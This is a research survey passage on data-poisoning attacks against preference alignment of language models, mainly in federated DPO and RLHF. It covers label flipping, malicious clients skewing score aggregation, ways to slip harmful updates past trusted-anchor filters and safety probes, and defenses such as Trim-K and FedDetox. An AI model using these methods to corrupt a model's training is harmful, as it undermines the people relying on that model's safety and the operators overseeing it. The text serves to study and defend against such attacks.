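RankPoison, an attack from the paper *RLHFPoison*, flips preference labels to make a model write longer answers while changing little else. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack in centralized training. They flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets, trained three models with DPO, and compared the answers with those of models trained on the original labels. They then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect.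 The table shows how much longer the answers became.

| Dataset | Model | Longer by, with 5% of labels flipped | Longer by, with fewer flips | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
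| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

Flipping one label in twenty clearly steered every model, although the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The 163% figure has a standard error of 55 points, and it averages the relative change for each prompt, so prompts with very short normal answers can dominate it. HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, so the 5% attack flips about 8,040 labels, while the smallest version for Phi-3.5-mini flips about 5,600. That version kept only half of the effect, so part of the reduction in flips on this dataset came from accepting a weaker attack.

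An attacker can save flips because a reward model doesn't learn from each label separately. If the model scores answers with $n$ fixed features, the labels affect it only through $n$ sums, one per feature, in which each label is weighted by the difference between the two answers' values for that feature. With one feature and three comparisons whose differences are 1, 1 and 2, flipping the first two labels changes the sum by as much as flipping the third, so an attacker can get the same reward model with one flip instead of two. The more comparisons there are per feature, the more ways there are to replace a set of flips with a smaller one. In simulations, savings appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one. On a third, small dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features, the method saved no flips.

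The attacker in this setting can read the whole dataset, which a malicious client can't do. A client can apply the same idea only to its own data, although it can also invent comparisons with large differences.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies attackers who add new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. In its training procedure, the developer fine-tunes the language model on the preferred answers and trains the reward model on the same data, so the poisoned comparisons affect both models. Using separate data for each model made the attack less effective. FedBis happens to have a similar separation, because clients' comparisons train only the selector and the server's own instructions train the language model.

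DPO has no such separation. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) as evidence that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data can corrupt DPO training and make a model unlearn its safety.

In a federation of ten clients with equal amounts of data, 0.5% of the total is a twentieth of one client's dataset, and 5% is half. But as with backdoors, poisoning rates from centralized training don't carry over directly to federated training.

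### What one flipped comparison does to the gradient

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, start from an exact description of a label flip. It applies to a simple kind of model, called log-linear, that scores each answer by multiplying a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ by trainable weights $\theta$. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The gradient of the DPO loss on one honest comparison is

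$$g = \beta\,(\sigma(h) - 1)\,v.$$

Flipping the label changes $h$ to $-h$ and $v$ to $-v$, and since $\sigma(-h) = 1 - \sigma(h)$, the gradient becomes

$$g^{\text{flip}} = \beta\,\sigma(h)\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g^{\text{flip}} - g = \beta v.$$

The shift doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it is the same at every point in training, but how it divides between the two gradients changes. When the model is undecided, $\sigma(h) = 0.5$, and the honest and flipped comparisons have equal and opposite gradients. When the model favors the honest answer with $\sigma(h) = 0.9$, an honest copy of the comparison contributes $-0.1\,\beta v$ and a flipped copy contributes $+0.9\,\beta v$.

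A malicious client in federated DPO would probably do more harm by writing comparisons on prompts no other client has than by flipping common ones. If all ten clients hold the same comparison and one flips it, training settles at $\sigma(h) = 0.9$, where nine honest gradients of size 0.1 with respect to $h$ balance one malicious gradient of size 0.9. The model still prefers the honest answer. If only the malicious client has comparisons on a subject, no honest gradient opposes it, apart from the side effects of training on other subjects.

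For a neural network, the two gradients differ by $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The latter gradients change as the model trains, so the shift is no longer fixed.

For log-linear models, Yang and colleagues base a defense called Trim-K on the fixed shift. The defender scores each comparison by the size of the shift a flip would cause, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, and removes the $K$ highest-scoring comparisons before training, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. The score is the same whichever answer is labeled "preferred", so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change it, and the defender doesn't have to work out which labels are false. A softer version gives the highest-scoring comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

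The theorem limits how far the gradient can move from its clean value to the sum of the error from discarding data and the effect of any flips that survive. If trimming removes $K$ of $N$ comparisons and $\delta$ is the highest remaining score, the surviving flips contribute at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. With $N = 1{,}000$, $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.5$, they contribute at most 0.056. Without trimming, the worst 100 flips, with an average score of 1.0, could move the gradient by as much as 0.1.

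Trimming also discards 100 comparisons that may have been honest, and the paper's formula bounds the resulting error by $(100 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 1.0)/1{,}000 = 0.15$. The total guarantee is therefore 0.206, which is weaker than the 0.1 for plain DPO. The guarantee for trimming is always weaker because the formula contains the plain DPO limit plus further terms. The real error from discarding data may be far below its bound, so trimming can still help, but experiments have to show that it does.

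Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels, where lower is better. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, which are the ones Trim-K removes, the defense cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker who chose flips to steer the model toward a particular policy, it cut the divergence by about 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, with both methods using the same extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, trimming could do more harm than the attack. The policy in these tests was a linear model with 384 features from a small text encoder, not a language model.

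Trim-K would be difficult to use in a federation because the clients hold the comparisons, and a malicious client would not trim its own. In FedBis, the server holds the dataset it uses for DPO, but the selector labels all of it. A biased selector could get any number of labels wrong, so the server cannot assume that $K$ is small.

### Averaging reward scores instead of models

Clients can also send the server scores instead of model updates. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treat each country in a set of international opinion surveys as a client. The server's model answers a survey question, every client scores the answer with its own small preference model, and the server combines the scores into one reward for reinforcement learning. They tested the minimum, the average, the maximum and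 an adaptive rule, all with honest clients only. The minimum protects the least satisfied group but may be too cautious, while the maximum can neglect underrepresented groups.

Suppose three honest clients score a good answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, and a malicious client scores it 0. The minimum is 0, the average is 0.64 and the maximum is 0.9. Using the maximum removes the effect of the malicious client's low score, but it also lets that client raise the score of a bad answer. If the honest clients give a bad answer 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15, and the malicious client gives it 1, the maximum is 1, and the model learns to prefer the bad answer.

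| Answer | Honest scores | Malicious score | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.9 | about 0 |
| Bad | 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

The minimum fails too, although the malicious client can't raise it. By giving every good answer 0, the client vetoes them all, and the bad answer wins with 0.1. Of these rules, only the average ranks the good answer higher. With these scores, it would do so until malicious clients made up about 41% of the total. (The table assumes that a higher score is better. Some of the study's rewards measure distance, so that lower is better, and for those the minimum and maximum swap roles.)

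The adaptive rule is the study's own proposal, and its results show high fairness among honest groups. It gives more weight to clients whose past scores are low. If $h_g$ is client $g$'s past score, its weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}},$$

and the reward is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$, where $r_g$ is the client's current score. When the scores are nearly equal, the server uses the plain average instead. If the honest clients have past scores of 0.85 and the malicious client has 0.1, the malicious client's weight is 0.998. The good answer then gets a reward of almost 0, and the bad one gets 0.36. A client that keeps reporting dissatisfaction takes control of the reward, and its unusual scores are also what cause the server to stop using the plain average.

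*APPA* (2026), which also uses adaptive weights, evaluates the trained model by its average score over all groups and its score for the worst-off group. If one group were malicious, moving the model toward that group's preferences could raise the worst-off group's score and look like an improvement in fairness.

Scores are easier to protect than adapters, because each is a single number in a known range. The server can reject an out-of-range score such as 50, and it can use the median, which gives 0.825 for the good answer and 0.175 for the bad one. The server also wrote the answers itself, so it can see which ones a client scored differently from the others, but not why the client disagreed.

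### Minority view or attack?

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar give the example of a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both may mark the same skeptical answer as better. If their comparisons and training are the same, they send the same update, so no test of the updates can tell them apart. Seeing the raw data wouldn't help either, because the clients differ only in their motives. Distances, clusters and probes can at most measure how unusual a client is.

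Among the robust aggregation rules tested earlier, those that favor updates close to their neighbors would tend to exclude the honest community along with the attacker. In ordinary instruction tuning, the model loses some unusual data as a result, but in preference alignment the exclusion can defeat the purpose, since a community may be included because its views differ.

The problem is less severe for some kinds of attack. A server operator can decide that the model shouldn't help anyone build a weapon, whatever a client prefers and why, and then judge only the behavior without having to judge the client's sincerity. The operator is more exposed on politics, religion and much of medical advice, because people honestly disagree and it may not want to impose an answer.

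Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argue elsewhere in the paper that federations are more robust than central pipelines, since a malicious client can influence only its own contribution and robust rules can limit the effect. The attacks on refusal described earlier are evidence against this. The paper also concedes that no existing method handles the identifiability problem, and suggests a few partial remedies as ways to make attacks harder.

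In the trusted-anchor defense, the server uses updates from a few clients it trusts to define a safe region, then filters out updates that are too long or point in too different a direction. The width of this region is hard to choose. If the server accepts any update whose cosine similarity to the anchors' average is at least 0.5, a malicious client can combine an ordinary update with a harmful part at right angles to it that is up to 1.7 times as long. A narrower region would exclude more honest clients. Honest clients' gradients also disagree most at the start. In Jiang and Sarkar's test with five honest clients, a measure of this disagreement fell from about 1,500 to 350 in ten rounds, and to between 150 and 200 by round 70. A fixed region that admits honest clients early would therefore be loose later.

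The anchors also make the result depend on who the server trusts. If all the anchors are large hospitals in one country, their safe region will reflect those hospitals' preferences. This remedy suits a federation with a few vetted institutions better than one meant to include people whom no institution represents.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar list clustering as a response to differing preferences, not to attacks. If each cluster keeps its own model, malicious clients can harm only the clusters they join, which will tend to be those whose members' data looks most like theirs. An attacker who imitates a minority view would therefore be grouped with the honest people who hold it. In FedBiscuit, the clusters vote on the training data for one shared model, so the minority has no model of its own and usually can't decide the vote.

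**Probing with safe prompts.** The server checks whether a client's update still ranks answers correctly on prompts with a known safe answer. FedBis makes this fairly easy, since the server can give each uploaded selector pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer and count how often it picks the refusal. A client that flipped most of its safety comparisons should stand out if one round of training shifts the count enough to measure. The test doesn't work when the server doesn't know which answer is right, as in the medical example. A malicious client could also train its selector to choose correctly on likely probes and be biased on other subjects.

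Another proposal is to assume that honest clients' preferences all lie within a certain distance of a shared starting point and to treat anything beyond that distance as an attack. This would give the server a clear rule, but it would classify the most unusual honest communities as attackers and miss attackers who stayed within the limit.

Probing is the most promising of these remedies against attacks that remove refusals, because the server knows the right answer in advance. No published study has tested any of them against malicious clients in federated preference alignment.

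### Filtering toxic data on the device

*FedDetox* addresses a different threat, clients that hold harmful data without knowing it. A phone's chat logs may contain hate speech or dangerous instructions, and in federated DPO nobody cleans the data centrally. Zhu and colleagues therefore filter the data on each device with MobileBERT, a 25-million-parameter model they train to imitate Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier too large for a phone. If MobileBERT classifies the prompt of a comparison as unsafe, the client makes a stock refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful response the rejected one.

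In the tests, ten clients fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO for 100 rounds, with two clients in each round. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful. Zhu and colleagues created some of the harmful examples by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, so the undefended run effectively tests federated DPO with a very high rate of flipped labels. The table shows the results in percent. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts, TAP is an automated method that refines jailbreaks, and XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

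| Test | Original model | Trained on poisoned data | With FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AdvBench | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Attack success, DAN | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Attack success, TAP | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Complies with unsafe prompts, XSTest | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| Complies with safe prompts, XSTest | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The filter restored most of the refusals of plain harmful requests and barely increased refusals of harmless ones. Jailbreaks usually succeeded against all three versions of the model, and the poisoned data didn't make the DAN prompts more effective. The TAP test used only 100 questions, so the difference between 67% and 61% could be chance. The model trained with DPO on clean data scored 45.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Poisoning lowered that score by 12 points,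 and the filter recovered only 5 of them.

Replacing harmful answers with refusals worked better than having clients discard the flagged comparisons. AdvBench attack success was 14.0% with replacement and 25.6% with discarding. This fits the earlier evidence on repairing a model with safety examples, except that here each client does the repair during training.

The protection depends on clients running the filter, and although careless clients will run it, malicious ones won't. The server receives only the adapter, so it can't tell whether the client cleaned its data, switched the filter off or swapped the refusals back. Honest clients' extra refusals would still push against the attack, but the malicious update would enter the average at full weight. The server would need proof that the client had trained on filtered data, and proving this for a whole round of DPO would be far harder than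 for a short list of positions like the one *INDEXGUARD* uses.

Distributing the filter also lets attackers test prompts against it. Someone who plants poisoned text in public data, hoping that honest clients will collect it, could rewrite the prompts until the filter accepts them. Often they wouldn't need to, because the filter checks only the prompt and can't detect a flipped label on a harmless question. The length attack, which lengthened answers in all six centralized tests, consists almost entirely of such flipped labels.
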